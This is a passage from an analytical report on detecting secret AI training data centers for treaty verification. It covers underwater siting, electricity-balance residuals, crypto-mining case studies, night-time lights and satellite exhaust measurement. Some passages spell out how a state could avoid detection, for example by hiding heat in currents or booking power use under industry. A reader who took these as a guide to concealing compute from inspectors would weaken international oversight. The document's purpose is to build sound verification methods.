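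Power and cooling are the easy part of building an underwater data center. Undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and cooling took only 3% of the site's power in Natick's first test in 2015. The study allows 150 to 200 MW for the cluster, which is reasonable for H100s. With Rubin chips, the cluster would need only 41 MW of IT power, or about 21 of the 2 MW units, so the seabed site could be much smaller than the study's.

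### Repairs on the seabed

Technicians at large clusters constantly unplug and reseat optical connectors, clean dust from fibers and replace failed links. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Teague and colleagues regard hands-on maintenance as the main obstacle to training underwater.

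Fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's Natick capsule failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because nitrogen prevents corrosion and no one was there to jostle the equipment. This reliability may not carry over to an AI data center, because Natick had no GPUs and dry nitrogen does little for faulty optical connections. Failed machines also stayed broken until Microsoft raised the capsule.

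Staff also need to touch the hardware less often than Meta's count of interruptions suggests. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports that the run needed significant manual intervention only three times, because software handled the rest. If each of the 419 interruptions had permanently disabled a different eight-chip server, the cluster would have lost a fifth of its servers in 54 days. The real loss would presumably have been much smaller, though one failed network switch can cut off many servers at once.

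A state that wanted to complete a single training run of a few months could therefore install spare servers and links and never open the containers. Teague and colleagues agree that spare capacity could replace repairs, but expect severe delays. The difficulty of repairs seems a bigger obstacle for a site meant to operate for years, because losses would accumulate and the owner would have to raise the containers to upgrade the chips.

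### Finding an underwater site

The sea hides heat well if it moves. The study estimates how much a cluster warms the water flowing past it by dividing its heat output by the heat capacity of that water:

warming = heat output ÷ (heat capacity per cubic meter × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

A current of 0.17 meters a second would keep the warming from a 200 MW cluster to 0.3°C, if the cluster is 100 meters wide and its heat mixes through 10 meters of water. Coastal currents are usually faster, and sea temperature naturally varies by at least 0.3°C. In nearly still water, a 150 MW cluster would raise the temperature by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a satellite might detect, so lakes and sheltered bays are poor hiding places. The same calculation applies to an underground site that discharges its cooling water into the sea.

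Thermal satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant produced about 5,900 MW of electricity and released its heat at the surface. SatVu's HotSat-2 takes sharper images but would not help much, because it lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for water vapor in the air.

Sound gives a searcher a slightly better chance. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the grid, 100 or 120 Hz, and Teague and colleagues put the combined sound of a large cluster at 127 to 147 decibels (on the scale used underwater, at a distance of one meter). They work out the detection range from how sound weakens in shallow water:

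loss in decibels ≈ 15 × log₁₀(distance in meters)

Background noise from ships sets a threshold of about 75 decibels, so the sound could fade by 52 to 72 decibels before it was lost. The formula gives a range of 3 to 60 km, but the seabed absorbs more sound over long distances, so the study's estimate is 5 to 20 km. The loudness is uncertain by 15 decibels either way. The estimate also assumes an alternating-current cable. A direct-current cable would need different seabed equipment, which would make a different sound.

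The US Navy's network for tracking submarines relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound over long distances, so it would be of little use for finding a data center near a coast. Listening buoys would have to be inside the 22 km of sea that a coastal state controls, and any hum they picked up could also come from ships, wind farms or pumping stations. To identify the source, inspectors would probably need to send a small underwater drone with sonar, which the host could easily notice. A treaty would have to permit such inspections, and a state that refused one would draw suspicion.

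Satellites cannot see a finished underwater site, because daylight fades too much before it reaches containers 30 to 35 meters down and radar does not penetrate seawater. But Teague and colleagues consider optical and radar satellite images the most useful tools for detecting a site while it is being built. They assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the pressure vessels. About 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site needs. Most of these ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off.

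Searching for the power cable would work less well if the cable looked like part of another project. Highlander's Shanghai site already draws its power from an offshore wind farm, and a searcher would have trouble telling a cable for the turbines from one for the servers. Shipyards may also become less of a bottleneck if factories can mass-produce the containers.

Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater data center is a possible way to evade a treaty, but a less likely one than an underground data center or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building. Failed parts are easier to replace in a mine, because technicians can walk in. An underwater site is also hard to defend, because saboteurs could disrupt its hard drives with underwater loudspeakers or cut its only cable.

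The study examines underwater sites in much more detail than the alternatives, so its ranking rests partly on judgment. The ranking also depends on when the site is built. If the owner laid the cable before a treaty took effect, inspectors would have missed the best chance to detect the site. They could then only watch for ships that kept returning to the same patch of sea to make repairs.

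## Looking for unexplained demand in electricity statistics

A site inside a mountain or on the seabed still needs its electricity, and most countries publish figures on how much electricity they generate and who uses it. If a hidden data center uses power that no published category of customer accounts for, the books should not balance. The test is a subtraction:

remainder = generation + imports − exports − losses − use by known sectors

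Meters at power plants and borders measure the first three terms. Losses are the energy that lines and transformers turn into heat. Utilities calculate the last term from their bills, sorted into categories such as heavy industry, services and households. Official energy balances list the remainder, usually as the "statistical difference", and it is rarely zero even in countries that aren't concealing any electricity use.

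A hidden site may leave no remainder. If the utility meters the site and records it as a factory, the sum balances, and the only oddity is that factories seem to use more power than their output requires. If nobody meters the site, its use is usually counted as losses, because many utilities calculate losses as the power they generated but did not sell. An unreported plant that supplies only the site does not enter the calculation. Koopmanschap and Barten add that policies encouraging data centers to generate their own power could make such plants look normal. A searcher therefore has to examine the sector figures and the loss rate as well as the remainder.

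Annual electricity totals come out quickly. China's National Energy Administration announced the country's 2025 total on January 17, 2026. Detailed balances by sector and fuel take much longer, and statisticians sometimes correct them years later. In 2015, China raised its figure for 2012 coal use by about 17% after a national economic census. Electricity is easier to meter than coal, so its revisions are normally much smaller, but even a small revision can exceed the demand of a single data center.

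### From the whole of China to one substation

China used 10,368.2 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The reference site would use 1.75 TWh a year at full load, or 0.017% of that. China's consumption grew by 5% in 2025, equivalent to adding one reference site about every 31 hours. *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, rounds the total to 10.4 trillion kWh (10,400 TWh), which adds 32 TWh, enough to run 18 reference sites for a year.

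Unexplained demand is more likely to be noticeable in statistics for smaller areas. In the table, the figure for an average province is China's total divided by its 31 mainland provinces and equivalent regions. The figure for Kyzylorda, a region in southern Kazakhstan, comes from a remark by the national grid operator's chief dispatcher that 1,200 MW equals the consumption of five such regions.

| Area | Yearly consumption (TWh) | The reference site's 1.75 TWh as a share |
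|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 10,368 | 0.017% |
| Average Chinese province | 334 | 0.5% |
| Kazakhstan, 2021 | 114 | 1.5% |
| A small country, about the size of Iceland's grid | 20 | 9% |
| One grid node carrying 500 MW on average | 4.4 | 40% |
| Kyzylorda Region | 2.1 | 83% |

Whether a site stands out depends on how accurate the remainder is. An error of 1% of total consumption would be good for a whole country. At that accuracy, the reference site running at full load would equal the error in a country that used 175 TWh a year, and would be three times the error in one that used 58 TWh. It would therefore stand out clearly only in a country or province that uses less than about 60 TWh a year. At a more typical load of 60–80%, the limit falls to 35–47 TWh. For the same computing capacity on Rubin chips, the limit would be 14–17 TWh.

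An average Chinese province is far above all these limits. If its consumption grew at the national rate, it would add 16 TWh a year, about as much as nine reference sites use. An analyst would have to explain nearly all of that growth before one more site could look suspicious.

The method is more sensitive at a single grid node. Good meters at a large substation are accurate to within half a percent, or 2.5 MW on a node that carries 500 MW. If the meters of all the customers below the node add up to 200 MW less than the flow into it, a large load is drawing unmetered power. Even if that load were spread across 20 sites of 9 or 10 MW each, one site would still draw about four times the meter error. But only the utility has these readings, and a site with its own meter would create no gap between the two totals.

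No one is known to have used the method to find a hidden AI data center. The closest cases involve cryptocurrency miners hiding from governments, which is a different problem from a government hiding its own site.

### Kazakhstan's missing megawatts

When China banned bitcoin mining in June 2021, many miners moved their machines to neighboring Kazakhstan, where power was cheap. Kazakhstan's share of the world's mining rose from 6.17% in January to 18.1% in the latest figures available that October, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*.

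Electricity use in Kazakhstan normally grew by 1 or 2% a year. On September 30, 2021, the energy minister, Magzum Mirzagaliyev, said it had grown by 7% in one year and linked the rise to cryptocurrency mining, bne IntelliNews reported. On November 5, his deputy put the growth over ten months at about 8%, or 1,000 to 1,200 MW. In February 2022, the ministry gave a lower figure for the full year, a rise of 6.1% to 113.89 TWh, according to a briefing published by the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan (2022).

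The gap between 8% and 6.1% is about 2 TWh, more than the reference site would use in a year. The two figures cover different periods, so some of the gap may be real. An academic article, *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, still gives the early estimate of 8% for the whole of 2021.

Taking 2% as normal growth, the unexplained part of the increase from the 2020 total of 107.3 TWh was:

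(6.1% − 2%) × 107.3 TWh ≈ 4.4 TWh

That is an average of 500 MW over the year, or two and a half reference sites. In December the ministry estimated that mining farms were using about 1,000 MW, with unregistered miners using roughly half of it (Qazaq Green, 2021). The two figures are consistent if most of the machines arrived after the Chinese ban and ran for about half the year. Some of the 4.4 TWh may have come from the economy's recovery after the pandemic.

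A load of this size shows up in the national total of a country like Kazakhstan. But officials could attribute it to miners only because they already knew about the Chinese ban and could see Kazakhstan's share of bitcoin mining rising at the same time. An analyst with only the electricity figures would have seen an unusual rise in demand, and could have suspected new factories or a hot summer.

Finding the miners required inspections. From February 18 to 20, 2022, teams from the energy ministry and the police shut down 34 illegal sites with a combined 202 MW, according to the prime minister's office in *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The energy ministry's count, relayed in Azernews' *Kazakhstan reveals several digital mining farms* (2022), was 13 farms for the same 202 MW over five days. That total is as much as the reference site draws,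 but it was spread across sites averaging about 6 MW by the first count or 16 MW by the second.

Regional statistics would have been a poor guide to these sites. Consumption in the southern zone of the grid had grown by 12%, twice the national rate, but the 34 sites, totalling 202 MW, were in the West Kazakhstan, Karaganda, Pavlodar and East Kazakhstan regions, none of them in the south. The south may also have had many illegal miners, since the raids lasted only a few days and the government said that illegal mining was going on in every region.

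The government then planned to use billing records to choose targets for tax and customs audits. In *Ministry of Digital Development, Innovation and Aerospace Industry developed comprehensive measures*, the prime minister's office describes a plan to list organizations and look up their past electricity use. By mid-March 2022, the country's Financial Monitoring Agency had forced 51 mining companies to stop, and another 55 had closed voluntarily, according to The Block's *Kazakhstan has confiscated nearly $200 million in mining equipment from unregistered miners*. OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Arrests 23 for Running Crypto Crime Ring* reports that the operators of the illegal farms included a former chairman of the state gas company and a former head of the national police's drug crime department. Miners with such connections may have been able to keep their load out of the official record longer than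 others.

Kazakhstan also badly wanted to find the unregistered cryptocurrency mines because they worsened its electricity shortage. The grid operator began rationing electricity in October 2021 after three large coal plants shut down. The government sent inspectors to look for the mines, which it would not have done if it had built them itself.

### Meters, drones and a TikTok video in Malaysia

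Illegal crypto miners in Malaysia mostly steal their power, usually by tampering with the connection so that the meter doesn't record the power they use. Between 2020 and August 2025, the state-controlled utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion) to mining at 13,827 premises, the energy ministry told parliament. *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* (Eng, 2025) lists the utility's responses, including a database of suspected premises and a pilot project to meter neighborhood transformers.

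If the utility valued the stolen power at 0.40 to 0.50 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, close to its ordinary prices, the losses amount to 9 to 11 TWh, or 1.6 to 2 TWh a year. Together, those premises therefore used about as much electricity as the reference site would.

The transformer meters let the utility apply the residual method to a single neighborhood. Each one records the electricity entering the neighborhood, and the utility subtracts what the customers' own meters record. The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025) describes how the gaps indicate theft. A gap narrows the search from a city to the buildings on one transformer, but it doesn't show which building is responsible.

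Malaysia has also installed 5.56 million smart meters, which report electricity use in near real time. Thefts detected among customers with these meters rose from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, according to Bernama's *DTM and Smart Meters Help Uncover More Electricity Theft* (2026). The energy minister credits the technology for the rise. That is plausible, but he did not estimate total theft, and a rising bitcoin price would also have drawn in more thieves.

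Most of the 5,133 thefts found among smart-meter users over the five years were probably not at the mines, because the losses were much smaller. They averaged about 8,000 ringgit each, or 41 million ringgit in total, while the average loss at the 13,827 mining premises was 330,000 ringgit. Smart meters seem to catch many small thefts, while the large ones bypass the customer's meter or happen where there is no smart meter.

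The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes how the authorities find the buildings that miners use. Drones scan rows of shops and empty houses for unexpected heat, while police carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Miners respond with heat shields, and some play bird recordings to cover the fan noise, which leads residents to call the police about the strange bird sounds. One mining operation moved into a half-empty shopping mall overlooking the Strait of Malacca in early 2022 and was gone by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of it went viral.

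A state hiding its own data center would have no reason to steal the power. The utility would install a proper meter, the flows at the transformer would balance, and drones would not be allowed to fly. The order of the search in Malaysia still carries over, with a gap in the electricity accounts used to find the neighborhood and then a sensor or a witness used to find the building. Foreign searchers, however, would not have the accounts.

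### Mining in China after the ban

China's miners are a closer match, because they hid from both outsiders and the authorities, and because the country is so large. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the earnings, to estimate where bitcoin is mined. The pools can see which internet addresses their members connect from. The Centre's estimate for mainland China in July 2021, a month after the ban, was zero.

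By the end of the year the data showed China with about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining, and Cambridge Judge Business School puts its share for the period to January 2022 at 21.11%. The school's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes the return to a sudden increase in covert mining. It is unlikely that so many machines were switched off in July and running again within months. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* gives the likelier explanation, that miners connected through foreign proxy servers until they judged it safe to stop. If so, the zero figure was wrong, and the data could not show by how much.

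The Cambridge researchers knew about this weakness. Before the ban, one pool's data showed a suspiciously large amount of mining in the coastal province of Zhejiang, apparently because miners elsewhere were connecting through servers there. The researchers spread that amount over the other provinces in proportion to their shares.

South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) reported a newer estimate from Hashrate Index, which put China's share of the world's mining at 14% at the end of October 2025. At about 200 MW for each 1%, that share would take around 2,800 MW, or about 25 TWh a year. Miners in China were apparently running the equivalent of 14 reference sites four years after the country banned mining.

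China's electricity statistics would not have revealed this mining, since 25 TWh is about 0.24% of national consumption. Outsiders know about it because the bitcoin network's total output is public and the pools recorded where their members seemed to be. An AI cluster training a model has no such public output. Even so, TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) notes that the public bitcoin data have no regional breakdown within China. Its evidence for Xinjiang comes from people in the supply chain who described shipments of machines to mines there.

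In China, mines with the combined load of several power stations have run for years without official permission. This is some evidence that national figures don't expose such a load. It is only weak evidence that 2,800 MW can stay hidden from people nearby, because local officials may well have known about many of the mines and looked away.

### How a state can bend the figures

A government that publishes its own electricity statistics can hide a data center by recording the site's use under another heading, without falsifying the total. For the reference site in China, either raising the reported loss rate by 0.017 percentage points or adding 1.75 TWh to the figure for chemical plants would be enough.

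Businesses have done something similar without the state's help. Investigators quoted by Narikbaeva in *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* say that power companies in East Kazakhstan spent two years secretly selling mining farms electricity meant for households and public buildings, and made 9 billion tenge from it. The power was presumably counted as household use, so the national balance would have included it in the wrong category.

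Economists have tended to trust electricity figures more than other Chinese statistics. As a precedent for energy monitoring, Wasil and colleagues cite research that compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. This precedent gives more reason to trust the electricity total than the breakdown by sector. It also concerns gaps of whole percentage points in growth, while the reference site would add less than 0.02 points to China's growth.

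Fuel statistics are another possible check. A coal plant burns about 0.3 kg of coal per kilowatt-hour, so supplying the reference site for a year would take roughly 500,000 tonnes. China burns more than 4 billion tonnes a year, so the site would be no easier to detect in coal figures than in electricity figures. If a country imports its fuel, the exporters' records would be harder for it to falsify than its own.

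Some states, such as North Korea, publish no electricity statistics. Outsiders rely on South Korean estimates that put North Korea's total at around 25 TWh a year. The reference site would use 7% of that, well above the threshold for standing out, but the estimate is too uncertain for a 7% change to be strong evidence of such a site. Where official figures are missing or suspect, satellite measurements of night-time lights can serve as an outside check.

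### Data centers in China's own statistics

China publishes some electricity figures for the sector that would contain an AI data center. Electricity use by information transmission, software and IT services rose by 17.0% in 2025, more than three times as fast as the country's total use, according to National Energy Administration figures reposted by GMTEight. The category includes telephone networks and software offices as well as data centers. It probably also leaves out some data centers, since a bank or ministry that runs its own servers may be counted under banking or government.

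The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, puts data centers at 1.68% of China's electricity consumption. That share of the 2025 total would be about 174 TWh. The reference site would use 1% of this, which is much larger than its share of the national total but still far too small to notice in a category growing by double digits. The Strategist also reports that many Chinese data centers stand idle, so a searcher cannot estimate expected use from the number of buildings.

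Independent estimates are no substitute for good official figures. Wei, in a 2025 paper on data center energy statistics, reports that published estimates of the world's data center electricity use in 2020 run from 196 to 1,200 TWh. The difference of over 1,000 TWh equals the annual use of more than 570 reference sites. The equation at the start counts data centers among its known sectors, so its remainder could take almost any value depending on which published estimate is used.

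Even an exact total for data center electricity use would not separate AI from other computing. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI. The AI share has almost certainly risen since, but official statistics do not report it separately.

### Using the figures against a declaration

The statistics are more useful once a state has made a claim that they could contradict. Suppose a treaty required each state to list its large AI data centers with their yearly electricity use. If a country that consumed 20 TWh a year declared none, and its consumption then rose by 9% in a year without a new smelter or a cold winter, inspectors would have good grounds to ask why. If the country pointed to a new factory, for example, inspectors could visit it.

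In China the same test would detect only a large program. Huawei chips equivalent to a million H100s, in the mix used at Horinger, would draw 2,500 to 2,900 MW at full load, or 22 to 26 TWh a year. That is 13 to 15% of the estimated total for China's data centers, enough to contradict a declaration if inspectors had reliable figures for the conventional data centers. A single site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would go unnoticed, and so would the whole program if the state recorded its electricity use as heavy industry.

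Before any treaty, the figures can at most help analysts decide where to search by other methods. An analyst who can get consumption by county might rank counties by growth that no known project explains, then buy high-resolution satellite images of the top few. The ranking would be most useful in thinly populated areas such as Kyzylorda, where a 200 MW load can rival the consumption of everyone else in the region, but of little use in a data center hub like Ulanqab, where everyone expects consumption to jump.

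## Night-time lights and other satellite checks on official figures

Foreign satellites record data that a government cannot alter, even if it misclassifies a data center's electricity use or publishes no statistics. Economists have long used satellite measurements of night-time light to check official growth figures, and the same data offer a rough test of reported electricity use. Satellites can also measure power plant exhaust, which is more closely related to electricity generation than street lighting is.

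### Two generations of sensors

The older measurements come from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), a series of US Air Force weather satellites. Engineers designed the satellites' sensors to detect clouds by moonlight, and the record of city lights was a by-product. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, explain that each satellite passes over every place on Earth between 8:30 and 10 p.m. local time. Government scientists discard nights with cloud, bright moonlight, aurora or forest fires, and average the rest into one map a year. The digital archive begins in 1992.

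Each pixel on these maps covers about 0.86 square kilometers at the equator and has a whole-number brightness value from 0 to 63. Once a city center reaches 63, the maps cannot show further growth, an effect called saturation. The sensor's amplification varies and is not recorded, so the same value can represent different amounts of light in different years. The original readings also cover wider, overlapping patches of ground, so light from a bright town appears in pixels that contain only fields.

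VIIRS, an American sensor that has supplied data since 2012, fixes most of these faults.

| | DMSP | VIIRS |
|---|---|---|
| Width of an original reading | About 2.7 km | About 750 m |
| Local time of overpass | 8:30–10 p.m. | About 1:30 a.m. |
| Brightness scale | 64 levels, saturates in city centers | Thousands of levels, rarely saturates |
| Calibration on board | No | Yes |

By 1:30 a.m. most shops and homes are dark, so VIIRS mainly records street lamps, ports and plants that work at night. It also misses blue light, a large part of what white LED lamps emit. When a city replaces its orange sodium lamps with LEDs, VIIRS can record a dimming even if the streets look just as bright. The new lamps also use less electricity, so an old relationship between measured light and power use may no longer hold.

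### Combining lights with official growth

Henderson and colleagues wanted better growth estimates for countries with poor statistics. They treat official growth (z) and the growth of lights (x) as two imperfect measurements of true economic growth (y):

z = y + error

x = βy + error

They first estimate how much official growth typically accompanies a given growth in lights, a coefficient they call ψ. It comes to about 0.3, so if one country's lights grew by 10% more than another's, its economy probably grew by about 3% more. The best estimate of true growth is then a weighted average:

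best estimate = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × growth predicted from lights

The weight on official figures, λ, depends on how reliable they are. If 90% of the variation in official growth is real in the 83 low- and middle-income countries with better statistics, λ is 0.85 in those countries and 0.48 in the 30 with the worst statistics.

Myanmar reported growth of 10.0% a year from 1992/93 to 2005/06, but its lights implied 3.3%. The combined estimate is:

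0.48 × 10.0% + 0.52 × 3.3% ≈ 6.5%

Burundi's estimate rose instead, from an official decline of 0.7% a year to growth of 1.1%. The country had been through a civil war, which probably disrupted its record-keeping.

The method assumes that errors in GDP are unrelated to errors in lights. The relationship between light and income is also uncertain. Henderson and colleagues put β, the percentage growth in lights for each 1% of true growth, at 1.15, but other assumptions about data quality gave values from 1.03 to 1.72. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, a World Bank working paper, found an elasticity of 1.55 for emerging and developing economies. Berliant and Weiss (2013), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space: A Comment*, dispute the model and outline an alternative that accounts for prices, since a government that makes electricity cheaper will increase the amount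 of light even if incomes don't rise.

### Autocracies and the dispute over China

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used lights to look for deliberate exaggeration. He compared 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, with the DMSP lights and an index of political freedom from Freedom House, an American organization. In simplified form, his test is:

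log GDP = a × log lights + b × (log lights × autocracy) + other terms

The same growth in night-time lights goes with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. If lights track the economy equally well everywhere, this suggests that autocracies exaggerate their growth. Martinez infers that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. For example, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper describes true growth of 2% being reported as 2.7%.

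Martinez (2017), in the draft *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, tests whether the gap arises because autocracies grow in ways that produce less light, for example through heavy industry. He reports that differences in economic structure, urbanization, electrification and statistical capacity do not explain it. He also finds a larger gap when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections and in years of low growth. The timing is his best evidence, because a country's mix of industries does not change with the electoral calendar. But the result is an average, so it cannot show that any one government lied.

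The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Global Finance's *Check The Lights For GDP Fakers* gives the early draft's estimate of the overstatement as "between 1.15% and 1.3%", which looks like a misreading of a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, or 15 to 30%. Magee and Doces also used lights in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* and estimated that dictatorships add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year to their reported growth.

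Global Finance names China among the countries that may have inflated their growth. Applying Martinez's average to China would turn a reported 6% into about 4.4%. But in a 2017 working paper, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin used lights to set the weights on various Chinese economic indicators, and concluded that true growth may have been higher than the official rate. Saturation could explain part of the disagreement. If the centers of China's richest cities had already reached the DMSP maximum of 63, their later growth would appear in GDP but not in the lights, and accurate GDP figures would look inflated.

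Economists using much the same satellite data disagree about whether China's official growth figures are too high or too low, so night-time lights could not determine something as small as one reference site's power demand.

### How well lights track electricity

Henderson and colleagues also found that, within a country, a 1% rise in electricity consumption went with a rise of about 0.49% in lights. The comparison accounted for 56% of the variation over time, including worldwide changes from year to year. The relationship is real but loose, and the electricity data leave out small off-grid generators. Testing it for a single town or county is much harder, because most countries don't publish local electricity figures.

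Night-time lights are a poor measure of electricity use in industrial areas because lighting takes only about 15% of the world's electricity, and much of that light stays indoors. An 800 MW smelter may have no more yard lamps than a much smaller factory. Some very bright places use almost no electricity. Flares that burn off unwanted gas at oil fields produce 3.1% of the light recorded over land worldwide and 30.7% in sub-Saharan Africa. In 1992, satellites also recorded bright patches of light from squid-fishing boats off South Korea.

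A data center is an extreme case of the mismatch. Suppose the reference site has 300 outdoor lamps of 150 watts each. They would use 45 kW, less than 0.03% of the site's 200 MW. A warehouse with the same car park would have the same lamps, and doubling the number of chips in the data center would not change them.

The lamps could still draw attention to a site in an otherwise dark place. Satellites had never recorded any light at Ilakaka, in southern Madagascar, before prospectors found sapphires nearby in late 1998. Within five years the town's glow was clearly visible. But Ilakaka was by then growing toward a population of about 20,000, whereas a data center needs few staff and its owner can switch off the lamps. Even with the lamps off, free Sentinel-2 images would show the cleared land.

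Night-time lights would also be a poor check on a country's total electricity use if the total left out a hidden cluster. In a country that uses 20 TWh a year, the reference site would add about 9%. Ordinary growth of that size would make the country about 4% brighter, but the cluster would add almost no light. A false total that omitted the cluster would therefore fit the lights better than the true one.

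We can learn little from night-time lights where there are almost no official figures to compare them with, as in North Korea. VOA (2022), the American government's broadcaster, describes the country as mostly black at night and puts its economy at about a sixtieth the size of South Korea's. Between 1992 and 2008, South Korea's average brightness rose by 72%, while North Korea's fell by 7.4% (Henderson and colleagues). Different satellites made the measurements in the two years, so a fall as small as 7.4% may not be real. The comparison is still good evidence that the North stagnated while the South grew.

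Night-time light data would not help much in a search for a data center in North Korea. The government could power the reference site by cutting electricity to homes for longer each day. The country would then get darker as its computing capacity grew, and an analyst would probably mistake the dimming for a sign of economic crisis.

### Exhaust from a data center's own turbines

Burning fuel in air at high temperature makes nitrogen oxides (NOx), which include nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). Nitrogen dioxide absorbs certain wavelengths of light, so a satellite can estimate how much of it is in the air below from reflected sunlight. The gas lasts only a few hours in daylight, so high readings stay close to the source. TROPOMI, on a European satellite, measures almost the whole world once a day. TEMPO, a NASA instrument in geostationary orbit, measures North America hourly during daylight, with pixels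 of about 2 by 4.5 km.

Two studies have used these instruments on the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. SpaceXAI began installing the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, in August 2025, and by the following August the site had 69, with a combined capacity of about 1,770 MW. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

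Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated the emissions from TEMPO data. A single image is too noisy, so they rotated each one to make the wind blow in the same direction and averaged two weeks of them. They then subtracted the pattern from before the turbines arrived. Adding up the nitrogen dioxide along a line across the plume gives its mass per meter, and the emission rate follows:

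NOx per second = NO₂ per meter × wind speed × 1.38

The factor of 1.38 accounts for nitrogen oxides other than nitrogen dioxide. To test the method, the researchers applied it to seven American power plants that measure their own exhaust continuously. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, and by 1.44 to 1.89 at individual plants. Correcting for this raised the estimate of Southaven's emissions after February 2026 from 489 to 870 kg an hour, give or take 165.

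Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, found that nitrogen dioxide above the area within 5 km of the Southaven turbines was about 49% higher from April to July 2026 than its average in the two previous years, after allowing for changes in the surroundings. The rise near Colossus 1 had been only 3%. Southaven's increase was the most abnormal among 656 urban locations in the United States, with a score of 4.63 compared with 1.82 for the next highest.

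Qiang and colleagues ran a second test that did not start from the site's address, and this is the most useful part of the study for a searcher. A program looked for lasting increases anywhere in the contiguous United States. Southaven ranked first or second in all 52 versions of the test that gave a ranking, and only a Colorado wildfire ever ranked above it. The increase fell by half within about 4 km of the turbines, so the search would narrow the location to a few kilometers. An analyst could then find the turbines in a sharper image.

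Two large power plants nearby could not have caused the rise in nitrogen dioxide, because they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did. Construction did not cause it either. The same method found no increase in 2025 at a large data center campus still under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana, so nitrogen dioxide is unlikely to reveal a site before its turbines start.

The two studies' estimates of the turbines' emissions differ by a factor of four. Qiang and colleagues calculated 216 kg an hour from the list of turbines, their operating hours and the typical emissions of each model, not from the satellite data. At those typical rates, even if every turbine on the site in August had run at full power, the fleet would have emitted about 720 kg an hour. That is less than the average Gauld and colleagues report for a period during most of which the fleet was smaller.

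Records of gas deliveries support the lower figure, since they imply 181 to 309 kg an hour in late summer. But that calculation also assumes the turbines run as cleanly as similar ones did in tests. The satellite estimate is probably too high, though dirty turbines could explain part of the gap. Either way, an analyst who estimated the site's power from its exhaust could be wrong by a factor of four, even with full details of the turbines.

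### What the reference site would emit

The result at Southaven depended on a very large fleet with few exhaust controls. The table applies emission rates from the two studies to a site that draws 200 MW. The diesel rate is the American limit for large emergency generators.

| Power source | NOx per MWh (kg) | NOx from 200 MW (kg an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines without SCR, from the turbine list | 0.46 | 92 |
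| Gas turbines without SCR, from the satellite estimate | 0.93 | 186 |
| Gas turbines with SCR | 0.04 | 8 |
| Grid power in the Memphis region | 0.18 | 36, spread over many plants |
| Diesel generators | 6.4 | 1,280 |

Qiang and colleagues estimate that they could have detected emissions as low as about 100 kg an hour at Southaven in spring. The reference site would be near that limit if its turbines had no SCR, and far below it if they did. Colossus 2 would also be far below it if SpaceXAI had already replaced the temporary turbines. Its permit for 41 permanent turbines implies about 47 kg an hour, which Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect. A site running on diesel would stand out, but it would need 40 tanker trucks a day, which few owners would want.

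Neighbors complained about noise in November 2025, before Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume by satellite in December. Qiang and colleagues calculate that their method would have detected the change by May 2026, when the fleet had grown to 1,500 MW. The nearest recently active official air monitor was 25 km away, too far to have helped.

The exhaust is most useful for finding an off-grid site in a closed state, where a searcher has no access to utility records or drone flights. GEMS, a South Korean instrument, measures East Asia hourly, with coarser pixels than TEMPO. A single new plant would be harder to pick out there against the pollution from existing factories and power stations. If the site uses grid power, the extra exhaust comes from plants that are already known, and a nuclear reactor emits none.

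### Carbon dioxide and hot furnaces

Carbon dioxide is a better measure of fuel use, because a plant can't easily remove it from the exhaust. But the air already contains so much of it that even a large plume raises the total above a pixel by about 1% or less. In 2017, Nassar and colleagues used NASA's OCO-2 satellite to estimate the daily emissions of a few American coal plants, and came within 1 to 17% of the reported figures. OCO-2 measures a strip about 10 km wide and returns every 16 days, so it rarely observes a given plant's plume.

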